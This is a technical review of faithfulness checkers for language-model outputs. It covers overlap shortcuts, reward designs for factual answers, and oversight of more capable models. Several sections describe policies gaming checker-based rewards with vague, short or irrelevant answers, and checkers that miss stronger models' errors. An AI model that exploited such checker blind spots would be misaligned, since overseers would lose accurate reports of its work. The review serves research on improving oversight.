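Loss Truncation leaves out the training examples that a model predicts worst. Ladhak and colleagues' selector checks the four models' outputs with a version of FactCC fine-tuned on human judgments and chooses the most abstractive one that passes.

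The Gigaword figures support a weaker claim than Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that earlier methods improved faithfulness mostly by copying more. Loss Truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points over ordinary BART, and its extra coverage would account for only about 0.6 of those points on the curve. However, neither Loss Truncation nor the DAE method did better than training on examples that copy more.

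With only 200 headlines per system, the sampling error is about 1.4 to 2.5 points, so even the selector's lead is uncertain. The selector also beat the curve on a second dataset, which contains how-to articles. On that dataset, the DAE method was slightly above the curve and Loss Truncation was slightly below it.

The selector also relies on a checker, but it favors new wording among the outputs the checker accepts. Training or selecting against a checker therefore doesn't have to increase copying.

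### Better scores on one metric

Raising the score on one metric may barely raise the scores on others. *X-FACTOR* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2022) had a summarizer write several summaries of each article, then used a metric to select the best. One of the metrics, FactGraph, compares the texts and graphs of their meaning. The table gives average scores on CNN/DM.

| Metric used to choose | FactCC score | SummaC score | FactGraph score |
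|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 38.2 | 78.0 |
| FactCC | 65.1 | 42.4 | 80.5 |
| SummaC | 50.9 | 52.5 | 79.5 |
| FactGraph | 49.1 | 44.0 | 88.6 |

Choosing summaries by their FactCC score raised that score by 22.6 points, but raised the SummaC score by only 4.2 and the FactGraph score by 2.5. On XSum, the same procedure raised the FactCC score by 12.5 points and the other two by less than one. The metrics use different scales, so these gains aren't strictly comparable. Some inflation is also inevitable, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors summaries that were scored too high by chance as well as good ones.

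The smaller gains on other metrics are some evidence that the summaries improved, but the metrics would also rise together if they shared a weakness. People didn't rate the chosen summaries, so we can't tell real improvement from a shared weakness.

Chaudhury and colleagues also used metrics to filter the training data. Given an article in which UN officials warned of genocide in South Sudan, a summarizer trained on data filtered by an entailment model wrote only that the civil war was "spiralling out of control". The summarizer trained on data filtered by SummaC reported the warning and named the UN refugee agency. This is only one example, but it illustrates how a summary can avoid errors by being vague.

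In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, adding short, content-free text to summaries raised several metrics' scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely moved. The additions were the same regardless of the source, so overlap is unlikely to explain the increase. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a policy on these metrics, so the experiment doesn't show that training would find this way of raising scores.

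### Rewards for factual long answers

Newer work trains language models to write long answers, rewarding them for agreeing with evidence from the web. These rewards check facts rather than compare an answer with one given source, but they create similar incentives. If the reward is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, an answer with a single correct claim gets the same reward as one with 50 claims, all correct.

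*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments such rewards could lead to short or irrelevant answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The researchers then compared several rewards for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

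| Reward | Correct claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Share correct | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Share correct and number correct | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Share correct and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |

In this comparison, the answers contained more supported claims, so the lower win rates didn't come from a loss of detail. Rewarding the number of correct claims made the problem worse, because the model added true but less relevant statements. A reward for relevance, based on whether a language model preferred the new answer to a reference answer, restored the win rate with little loss of accuracy. All of these figures come from automatic evaluators, and no human ratings confirmed them.

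Other methods make answers vaguer or remove doubtful details. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators found that biographies from a model fine-tuned for factuality were vaguer overall than the original model's, though they still contained some details. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains on examples that omit only as much low-confidence content as a chosen level of factuality requires. At the strictest level, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, while the comparison methods produced no such outputs.

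Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used an all-or-nothing reward to cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B's long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward based on the share of correct claims. The stable number of correct claims is surprising because an all-or-nothing reward might seem even more likely to shorten answers. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is error-free about 90% of the time, but one with 50 claims only 36% of the time.

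The checker looks for contradictions with retrieved documents instead of requiring support for every claim. Reworded claims and reasonable inferences can therefore pass even if no passage states them, but so can made-up claims that no passage contradicts. A KL penalty also kept the policy close to the original model, which may have helped preserve detail.

### Where copying is useful

Copying is a sensible way to avoid errors in some tasks. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) deliberately trains a model to put passages from its source into its answers. Training on only 365 examples improved results by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, a test of whether models follow the text they are given. A reader can also check a copied passage by finding it in the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* recommends plain faithfulness rewards for applications that need exact quotations,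 such as finding the wording of a clause in a contract.

Copying isn't completely reliable, though. The policies that copied most in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* were 90% accurate on TL;DR and 95% on CNN/DM. Copying also fails when the source only implies the answer. Someone who asked for the margin of the budget vote would get "seven votes to two" and have to subtract to find that it was five.

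## How can dependence on overlap be measured and reduced?

A developer can measure a checker's dependence on overlap by sorting its errors by overlap and by testing it on pairs of claims that differ only in wording or only in facts. Some training methods reduce missed errors in copied text, but they tend to add false alarms and help little with reworded text. Checkers trained on harder examples, or that reason before deciding, score better overall, but their published scores don't show how their errors vary with overlap.

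### A test procedure

1. Sample claims from the policy in its current form, and have people label each one as supported or unsupported without seeing the checker's verdict.
2. Measure each claim's overlap with its source, and sort the claims by overlap and by label.
3. Count the false alarms among supported claims and the missed errors among unsupported ones, separately for each level of overlap.
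4. Run a baseline that sees only the overlap on the same claims.
5. Test the checker on matched pairs, some that change only the wording and some that change only the facts.

Labeling takes the most time. Annotators in Seo and colleagues' study took about four minutes per claim. At that pace, two people labeling the same 1,000 claims would need about 130 hours in total. However, those annotators were reviewing disputed claims, which probably take longer than most.

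The sample should include near-copies of the source, because checkers have tended to miss small errors in copied text. Seo and colleagues left near-copies out as too easy. Godbole and Jia advise benchmark builders to sample from every range of overlap.

### Two checkers with the same score

The counts in this example are invented. People label 1,000 claims from a policy, half with high overlap and half with low, and two checkers judge them all.

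| Claims | Number | Checker A's errors | Checker B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, supported | 440 | 4 (1%) | 24 (5%) |
| High overlap, unsupported | 60 | 42 (70%) | 12 (20%) |
| Low overlap, supported | 360 | 36 (10%) | 216 (60%) |
| Low overlap, unsupported | 140 | 28 (20%) | 8 (6%) |

Checker A accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 65% of unsupported ones. For Checker B, these rates are 70% and 90%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%, but A misses most errors in copied text, while B rejects most correct rewordings.

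Suppose the policy then rewords more, so that 800 of every 1,000 claims have low overlap. If all the rates within each overlap group stay the same, A's balanced accuracy rises to 84% and B's falls to 73%. B now rejects 47% of all supported claims instead of 30%. A developer who had treated the two checkers as equally good would have to label new claims to discover the difference.

These rates are uncertain when cells are small. Checker A missed 42 of 60 unsupported copies, a 70% miss rate with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. If a policy rarely makes mistakes when copying, the developer may need thousands of labels to fill this cell, unless they deliberately look for such mistakes.

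### An overlap-only baseline

The simplest baseline accepts every high-overlap claim and rejects every low-overlap one. In the example, it accepts 55% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. Both checkers beat it overall. Within either overlap group, the baseline gives every claim the same verdict, so it scores 50%. Checker A scores only 65% on copied claims and checker B only 67% on reworded ones, so each improves little on the baseline in its weaker group.

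A trained baseline can find patterns that a simple cut-off misses. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) trained a model on premise and hypothesis pairs after hiding every word the two did not share. The model chose the correct label from MNLI's three options 56% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

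They then collected the pairs this baseline got wrong into a hard test set. An ordinary entailment model built on BART scored 86.4% on all pairs and 79.7% on the hard ones. Mislabeled pairs tend to end up in a hard set made this way, so the 6.7-point drop may overstate the model's dependence on overlap. As a second measure, Asael and colleagues correlated the model's predictions with the baseline's and got 0.17.

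A small drop isn't enough to make a checker good. Asael and colleagues also built a model that could not favor a label on the basis of shared words alone. It learned to reconstruct the full pair of sentences from the shared words B and a label y, and then chose a label by Bayes' rule:

p(y | B, R) ∝ p(R | y, B) × p(y | B)

R is the rest of the text. They set p(y | B) equal for all labels, so the shared words could affect the choice only through how well they fit with the rest of the text. The model's accuracy was 63.7% on all pairs and 65.6% on the hard ones, and its correlation with the baseline was close to zero. But the ordinary model was 14 points better on the hard pairs. Reconstructing whole sentences is difficult, and most of the words in them don't affect the label.

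### What matched pairs add

Matched pairs can separate the effect of wording from the size of the errors and the difficulty of the claims, which sorting errors by overlap can't do. Suppose each of 100 sources comes with four claims like the earlier ones about the council vote. Two copy the source's wording and two reword it, and in each pair one claim is correct and the other has one wrong number. These counts are also invented.

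| Claim | Accepted by A | Accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, correct | 99 | 95 |
| Reworded, correct | 94 | 52 |
| Copied, one wrong number | 46 | 9 |
| Reworded, one wrong number | 44 | 5 |

Checker A misses the wrong number about equally often in copied and reworded claims, so its poor results on the policy's copied claims must come mostly from something else, such as smaller errors in those claims. It needs training on small errors, and removing an overlap shortcut would not help much. Checker B changes its verdict on 43 of the 100 correct claims when only the wording changes, so it needs training on reworded claims.

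Language models can write such pairs cheaply, but some pairs will be faulty. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test of surface cues, about 6% of the edits changed the correct label, even though models got feedback and tried again when an edit failed a check. If a checker changes its verdict on only a similar share of pairs, faulty pairs alone might explain those changes.

### Retraining entailment models

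The most direct remedy is to train on examples in which the shortcut fails. With HANS-like pairs in its training data, BERT scored almost perfectly on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. But BERT might just have memorized the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the training data.

BERT learned some of the missing types anyway, such as sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably". It got every entailed passive wrong, such as the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer". The training data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT may have learned to reject any pair with a passive premise. An overseer that did the same would raise false alarms instead of missing errors.

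The added examples also helped on a separate set of comparisons with the two sides swapped, greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones. However, every HANS pair has full overlap, so these examples don't train a model on reworded text.

*Product of experts* reduces the shortcut without new examples. A weak model, which tends to learn superficial cues, is combined with the main model during training:

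combined prediction = softmax(log p_weak + log p_main)

Product-of-experts training multiplies the probabilities that a weak model and the main model give each label, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 because all the words match, while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.9. If the pair really is entailed, the main model has little left to learn from it. If it isn't, the main model has to raise its own probability of non-entailment to 0.9 to bring the combined one to 0.5. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, and it is used without the weak model after training.

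Rajaee and colleagues compared this method with further training on "forgettable" examples, which a simple word-based model either never learns or learns and then forgets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 |
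| RoBERTa, standard | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 85.6 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 |

On HANS, product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs but raised its balanced accuracy only from 63.9% to 66.9%. At these rates, if a checker received 1,000 fully copied claims, 900 of them supported, product of experts would reduce missed errors from 71 to 38 but raise false alarms from about 14 to 256. Forgettable examples would give a much better trade-off, with 44 missed errors and 74 false alarms.

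Product of experts did better on WANLI, a set of pairs that GPT-3 wrote and crowdworkers checked. It raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6%, while forgettable examples raised it only to 59.0%. So product of experts does more than make the model stricter, though that is its main effect on HANS.

None of the methods fixed the bias against low-overlap pairs. This may be because accepting such pairs often takes knowledge, and reweighting training pairs doesn't add any. Full-overlap pairs mainly require the model to attend to word order.

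Ravuru and Srivastava used a version of product of experts whose weak model saw only the surface cues they had found. This method raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points to 65.0%, with little loss on MNLI. RoBERTa scored 74.5% without it, so better pre-training helped more than debiasing BERT.

### Hiding density from a metric

Durmus and colleagues tried to make a summary metric ignore density, which measures how long a summary's copied passages are. Their model builds an internal representation of an article and its summary. One part of the model uses this representation to predict faithfulness, and another uses it to predict density. During training, they reversed the signal that the density predictor sends back to the rest of the model. Training therefore improves the density predictor while changing the representation to make density harder to predict. If this works, the faithfulness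 predictor can no longer rely on density.

The metric correctly ranked 59.2% of pairs among abstractive, faithful summarizers, compared with about 38% for FactCC and DAE. The fairest comparison is with the same model trained without the density predictor, which ranked 27.7% correctly. This group has only about 28 pairs, so the gain is roughly nine pairs. Accuracy on all 120 pairs rose from 77.9% to 85.3%, also about nine pairs, so nearly all of the improvement was within the smaller group.

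The method should help there, but eight summarizers are too few to establish that it does. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28, from 0.59 for FactCC. A perfect metric's correlation should be about 0.38, so the training may have removed some useful information along with the shortcut.

### Training data that combines facts

Another approach is to train a checker on claims that it can't verify by finding one similar sentence. MiniCheck does this by taking claims that need two sentences for support and removing one of those sentences from the document. But removing a sentence can also remove words that the document shares with the claim, so overlap may still help predict the label. This could be one reason MiniCheck's errors still vary with overlap.

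Seo and colleagues built claims that draw on several documents. They had a language model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer that question from another article. For example, the fact that computers execute programs led to the question of what a program is. After several rounds, the model combined the facts into one claim. To make unsupported claims, the researchers removed some of the documents or changed details.

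ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 57,000 existing entailment examples and 25,200 new ones, scored higher than a model of the same size trained only on the existing examples. Macro F1 was 81.0 rather than 75.6 on Hover and 66.0 rather than 58.5 on CoverBench, the two benchmarks that require more reasoning. On LLM-AggreFact, the gain was only 0.3 points.

Some of the gain on Hover may come from training on similar material, since Hover and ClearCheck's training data both use Wikipedia. The gain on CoverBench is better evidence of a general skill, though ClearCheck also had more training data. These scores don't show whether ClearCheck raises fewer false alarms on reworded claims.

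### Splitting outputs into single claims

A wrong detail is easier to miss in a long claim, so splitting outputs into single facts might help checkers catch it. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims and ten checkers judge the parts. No checker's average macro F1 changed by more than 0.6 points. MiniCheck's, for example, went from 80.7 to 80.8 and GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 85.9. Most claims in these tests were already single sentences, so splitting might matter more for whole summaries.

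Splitting an output into single facts doesn't remove dependence on overlap, because each fact can still repeat the source's words or replace them. It can also add false alarms if every fact has to pass for the output to pass. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck overestimated one dialogue summarizer's error rate by 30 points when whole summaries were counted, but by only 12 points when single sentences were counted (it flagged 31% of sentences, while people found errors in 19%).

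### Checkers that reason before deciding

A checker that writes out its reasoning can compare a claim with its source one detail at a time. FaithLens writes its reasoning, then an explanation, then a verdict. To train it, Si and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 produce examples of all three. They kept an example only if its verdict was correct, its explanation made the right answer more likely, and the example helped the model with a varied set of other claims.

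They then trained FaithLens with reinforcement learning, giving it one reward for a correct verdict, another if its explanation led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct verdict, and a third for following the output format. An explanation can earn the second reward without reflecting how FaithLens reached its own verdict.

The table gives macro F1 scores on the corrected labels from Seo and colleagues.

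| Checker | CNN/DM | XSum | Hover | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 75.5 | 65.5 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens, 8 billion parameters | 84.9 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 86.4 |

Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 11 points on both CNN/DM, where summaries mostly copy the source, and XSum, where they mostly rephrase it. This is encouraging because a checker that had only become stricter or more lenient would probably not improve on both. But the corrected CNN/DM sample has only 21 unsupported summaries, so catching one more raises the share of errors caught by almost five points.

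FaithLens's lead over MiniCheck doesn't come from reasoning alone. Its average was 81.2 without the data filtering and 82.6 without reinforcement learning. Seo and colleagues found that ClearCheck scored about the same whether it reasoned first or answered directly. The difference may be that ClearCheck had only imitated another model's reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also rewarded FaithLens for getting the verdict right.

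### Larger judges with a few examples

Developers can also use a larger general model and show it some worked examples. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Adding them raised Llama 3.3 70B's macro F1 from 78.1 to 84.8 and o1's from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in their study. Different sets of examples gave similar results.

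Examples can also teach a model to rely on overlap. Three ordinary MNLI examples made a Llama 2 model judge nearly all non-entailed HANS pairs to be entailed. A safer set would include false claims that reuse the source's words and true claims that reword it, so that overlap doesn't predict the label.

Cost limits the use of large judges in training. In Si and colleagues' comparison, checking 1,200 claims cost $140.60 with o1, $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with FaithLens. At those prices, checking a million claims in a training run would cost about $117,000 with o1 and about $80 with FaithLens.

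### Tuning the cut-off with human labels

A developer who only needs to know how often a policy makes unsupported claims can use a correction that takes less work. Godbole and Jia scored outputs from six language models with Bespoke-MiniCheck. They used human labels for one model's outputs to choose a cut-off, then estimated the error rates of the other five. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the estimates were from the human-labeled rates.

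| Task | Original cut-off | Tuned to match the error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy | Adjusted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers from web passages | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Text from structured data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Tuning the cut-off to match the labeled error rate improved the error-rate estimates on every task, while tuning it for balanced accuracy made them worse. When 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, catching 10 more errors raises balanced accuracy as much as 90 more false alarms lower it, and those false alarms inflate the estimated error rate.

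Adjusted counts leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. If a checker flags a share of claims as unsupported, then

estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example, Checker B flags 42% of claims, has a false-alarm rate of 30%, and catches 90% of errors. The formula gives (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.20, which is the true rate of errors. But B rejects 240 supported claims, and the formula can't be used to identify them.

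A tuned cut-off has the same limitation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a developer adjusts the cut-off until the checker flags 200. It might flag 120 unsupported claims and 80 supported ones. Its estimate that 20% of claims are unsupported would be right, because the 80 false alarms balance the 80 missed errors. But an overseer that accepts, rejects or rewards individual outputs would act on all 160 wrong verdicts.

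The balance also depends on the policy. If the policy improves until only 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker's error rates stay the same, the checker will flag 60 unsupported claims and 90 supported ones. The estimated rate of unsupported claims will be 15%, when the true rate is 10%.

Drift can cause larger mistakes because it also changes the checker's error rates. After Checker B's policy moves to 80% low-overlap claims, B flags about 59% of them. With B's old error rates, the adjusted-count formula puts the policy's error rate at 48%, while the true rate is 25%. The developer might conclude that the policy had become much less reliable when it had mostly changed its wording.

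Fresh labels matter even more when a model is trained against the checker, because this training favors claims the checker wrongly accepts. Godbole and Jia's six models were not trained against Bespoke-MiniCheck, so their results don't show how well a tuned cut-off would work after such training.

Calibration is also harder with better policies, because they make few errors from which to estimate the checker's rates. When Godbole and Jia used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the fewest errors, the adjusted counts for CNN/DM summaries were off by an average of 65.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the cut-off tuned to match the error rate.

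## What does this mean for overseeing models more capable than their overseers?

A checker's error rates on today's models may not hold for more capable ones, but existing studies don't show that word overlap is the reason. In one comparison of answers based on web passages, the stronger policy set off fewer false alarms than the weaker one. On mathematics and other reasoning problems, checkers missed more of the stronger policies' errors. If stronger policies reword more, checkers that depend on overlap should instead raise more false alarms on their answers and miss fewer of their errors.

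### Where scalable oversight relies on sources

Many proposals for scalable oversight have the overseer check whether an output follows from a text, which is easier than checking whether it is right. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short passages of a book, then to summarize those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A person could judge each summary against the shorter texts it summarized without reading the book. People who had read the books gave about one in twenty of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, roughly the average score for human-written summaries.

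Checking one level at a time limits how far the wording can drift in any single comparison, but each check assumes that the level below is correct. If each level introduced undetected errors into 3% of the claims that were still supported, 11.5% of the claims would be unsupported after four levels (1 − 0.97⁴).

Research agents now pass notes to one another in a similar way. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used an automated check to compare each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of excerpts from single pages had a problem, as did 62% of sentences in summaries of several pages. Most problems at these early stages were unsupported claims, while most in the final report were citation mistakes. The exact rates are uncertain because the check agreed with people on only 76% of 50 sentences, with a margin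 of error of about 12 points.

Debate uses sources differently. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. A program marked a quotation as verified if its exact words occurred in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, while model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks without such a text.

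An overseer can also check an agent's report on its own work against a log. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a checker that compares reported numbers with the experiment log, allowing for small differences and changes of unit. It checks claims about methods by their textual overlap with the cited part of the log. If the log reads "trained on set A and tested on set B", the false claim "trained on set B and tested on set A" contains the same words. The true claim that the agent "held out set B" shares far fewer words with the log.

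### True quotations and false conclusions

Exact quotations are easy to verify, but an accurate quotation may not support the conclusion drawn from it. A debater who wanted to show that Mayor Ortiz opposed the budget to the end could quote "her objection" from the council's record. The program would verify those words, although they come from a sentence about her withdrawing it. In a debate, the opponent can point this out, but in an ordinary citation check the checker has to notice the missing context itself.

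Word overlap can't establish whether a passage supports a claim. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much vocabulary scientific claims share with passages that support or refute them. The average overlap was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabularies. A trained checker separated the two groups better, but at its normal setting it still accepted 46% of unsupported claims.

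Confirming that a cited work exists is also a weak check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated lookup that agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. The paper added a judge with web search, but only for citations that the lookup had not confirmed as real. A citation to a real work that doesn't support the claim would therefore still pass.

### The argument in four premises

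The worry about more capable policies rests on four premises:

1. Checkers use overlap with the source when they decide whether it supports a claim. Researchers have measured this in older entailment models, but for recent judges it is an inference from their patterns of error.
2. More capable policies reuse less of the source's wording. This is mostly an assumption.
3. A checker's errors therefore change as policies improve, with fewer missed errors and more false alarms. This is an inference, and the closest measurements mostly point the other way.
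4. Tests on weaker policies therefore give a misleading picture of how well a checker will oversee stronger ones. Researchers have measured failures of this kind, but overlap has not been shown to cause them.

The strongest evidence for the first premise comes from experiments like Ravuru and Srivastava's, which removed word overlap and observed how the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa changed. No comparable experiment appears to exist for the frontier models used as judges in 2026.

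### Do more capable policies copy less?

Large language models can reword and combine sources better than the summarizers of 2019, but whether they do so more often as they improve depends on their instructions and training. A prompt such as "Do not infer" encourages a capable model to stay close to the source, and training against a faithfulness checker can make a model copy more from its sources.

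The studies that compare checkers across policies generally don't report how much each policy copied from its sources, so it's unclear whether a change in a checker's errors comes from the wording, the difficulty of the claims or the kind of mistake the policy makes.

### Do a checker's errors change with the policy?

Godbole and Jia report how many of each policy's claims people labeled unsupported and how many the checkers flagged. These counts limit how many false alarms a checker could have raised: at most the number of claims it flagged and, if it flagged more claims than people labeled unsupported, at least the difference.

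| Policy and task | Unsupported, according to people (%) | Flagged by GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Flagged by Bespoke-MiniCheck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answers from web passages | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, answers from web passages | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4, expert questions, sources read first | 11.7 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4, expert questions, sources found afterward | 22.1 | 52.8 | 74.8 |

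On web passages, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of GPT-4's claims but at least 17.4% of Llama 2's. Bespoke-MiniCheck shows the same difference, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo wasn't just favoring text from a related model. The more capable policy set off fewer false alarms, perhaps because it stayed closer to the passages or wrote clearer sentences.

On the expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms made up at most 8.7% of the claims when GPT-4 read sources before answering, and at least 30.7% when GPT-4 answered first and a search found sources afterward. Answers written without seeing a source probably share fewer of its words, so the result fits a checker that relies on word overlap. But sources found afterward may also leave more for the checker to infer, and the experts who labeled the claims may have filled gaps from their own knowledge. In either case, the way GPT-4 used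 its sources greatly changed the share of false alarms, even though its capability stayed the same.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of both problem solvers and checkers more systematically. It used 14 open models and GPT-4o in both roles, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions testing knowledge and reasoning. It measured error detection only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, to keep difficulty from distorting the comparison.

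Stronger solvers' errors were harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. At those rates, if the weaker solver got 50 of 100 problems wrong and the stronger one 20, Qwen2.5-72B would accept 16 errors from the weaker solver and about 17 from the stronger. The stronger solver's extra accuracy would not reduce the number of errors accepted.

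Zhou and colleagues suggest that weaker models tend to contradict themselves, while stronger ones stay consistent with an early mistake. A checker that relies on visible contradictions would miss the second kind of error. Word overlap can't explain why the checkers missed more errors from stronger solvers, because the checkers don't compare solutions with a source in these tasks. They also accepted correct solutions from stronger solvers slightly more often, so they raised fewer false alarms.

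A checker weaker than the policy can still raise false alarms, also because it gets the problem wrong itself. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. A judge overseeing a more capable analyst could likewise reject a sound conclusion because it had failed to reach that conclusion itself.

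### Does testing on weaker policies mislead?

Goo and colleagues show how a test on easy errors can overstate a checker's reliability. They wanted a rule that would catch at least 90% of unsupported citations. To set it, they scored n citations known to be unsupported, sorted the scores from lowest to highest and took the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the cut-off, where α is the share of errors that the rule may miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 unsupported citations and α = 0.1, k is 90. The rule then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th of the 99.

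This guarantee holds if new unsupported citations resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. In the test data, the unsupported citations were passages from the right paper that didn't answer the question, and the checker scored them 0.20 on average. Unsupported claims from another dataset were closer in content to their passages and averaged 0.50. The same cut-off missed 63% of them, instead of the guaranteed 10%. Setting a new cut-off on harder examples restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations.

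Error rates can also fall. The strictest of Goo and colleagues' checkers rejected 75% of the supported claims in a set of human-labeled scientific claims. It flagged no more than about 18% of all citations in research agents' answers, so its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower. The agents' claims were probably easier to match to their passages.

Neither comparison varies the strength of the policy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) comes closer by training judges on some models' responses and testing them on responses from newer or older models. Most of the judges had trouble with newer models' responses and less trouble with older models' responses. These judges evaluated answers in general, so the results may not apply to checking claims against a source.

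*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should test a checker on errors made by the policy it will oversee, because some of those errors may get past the checker every time. A checker might accept 30% of errors on average. If each check were independent, only 2.7% of errors would pass three checks. But if a quarter of the errors always passed and the rest passed 7% of the time, the average would still be about 30%, and 25% of errors would pass all three. Adding more checkers with the same weakness would not help much.

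### How accurate are checks on research reports?

Research reports are hard to check because they combine many sources and can contain hundreds of claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 claims from such reports. The checkers had to search the wider literature rather than rely only on the cited source, so the test covers whether claims are true as well as whether their sources support them. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply the error rates in the last two columns.

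| Checker | Underlying model | Accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) | Missed errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5 | 63 | 23 |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1 | 1 | 78 |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen3-32B | 72.5 | 23 | 34 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 12 | 25 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2 | 8 | 20 |

VeriScore, an older method that judges claims from search-result snippets, rejected most of the supported claims, while GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim. Huang and colleagues explain that a single passage rarely supports a whole claim in these reports, but a page on the right topic is easy to find. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, generates detailed follow-up questions about each document and makes fewer errors overall.

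In law, *GANDR* (2026) compares an automated citation check with two law-trained annotators on 148 assertions. The tool found 87.5% of the assertions the annotators questioned, and about 80% of its flags were justified. The annotators saw only the assertions the tool had extracted, so the test would not reveal any it had missed. Citation checkers can also skip claims that carry no citation of their own. *DEER* (2025) points out that the sources for such claims often appear in an earlier sentence or section, and a policy's own conclusions could easily fall into this group.

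Checkers give widely different results for reports by the same agents. In Goo and colleagues' tests, five checkers' estimates of the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to 18%. Among three of them, 60% to 80% of the citations flagged by one were accepted by another. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% from one benchmark, but these differences between checkers make it risky to compare that range with figures from another benchmark.

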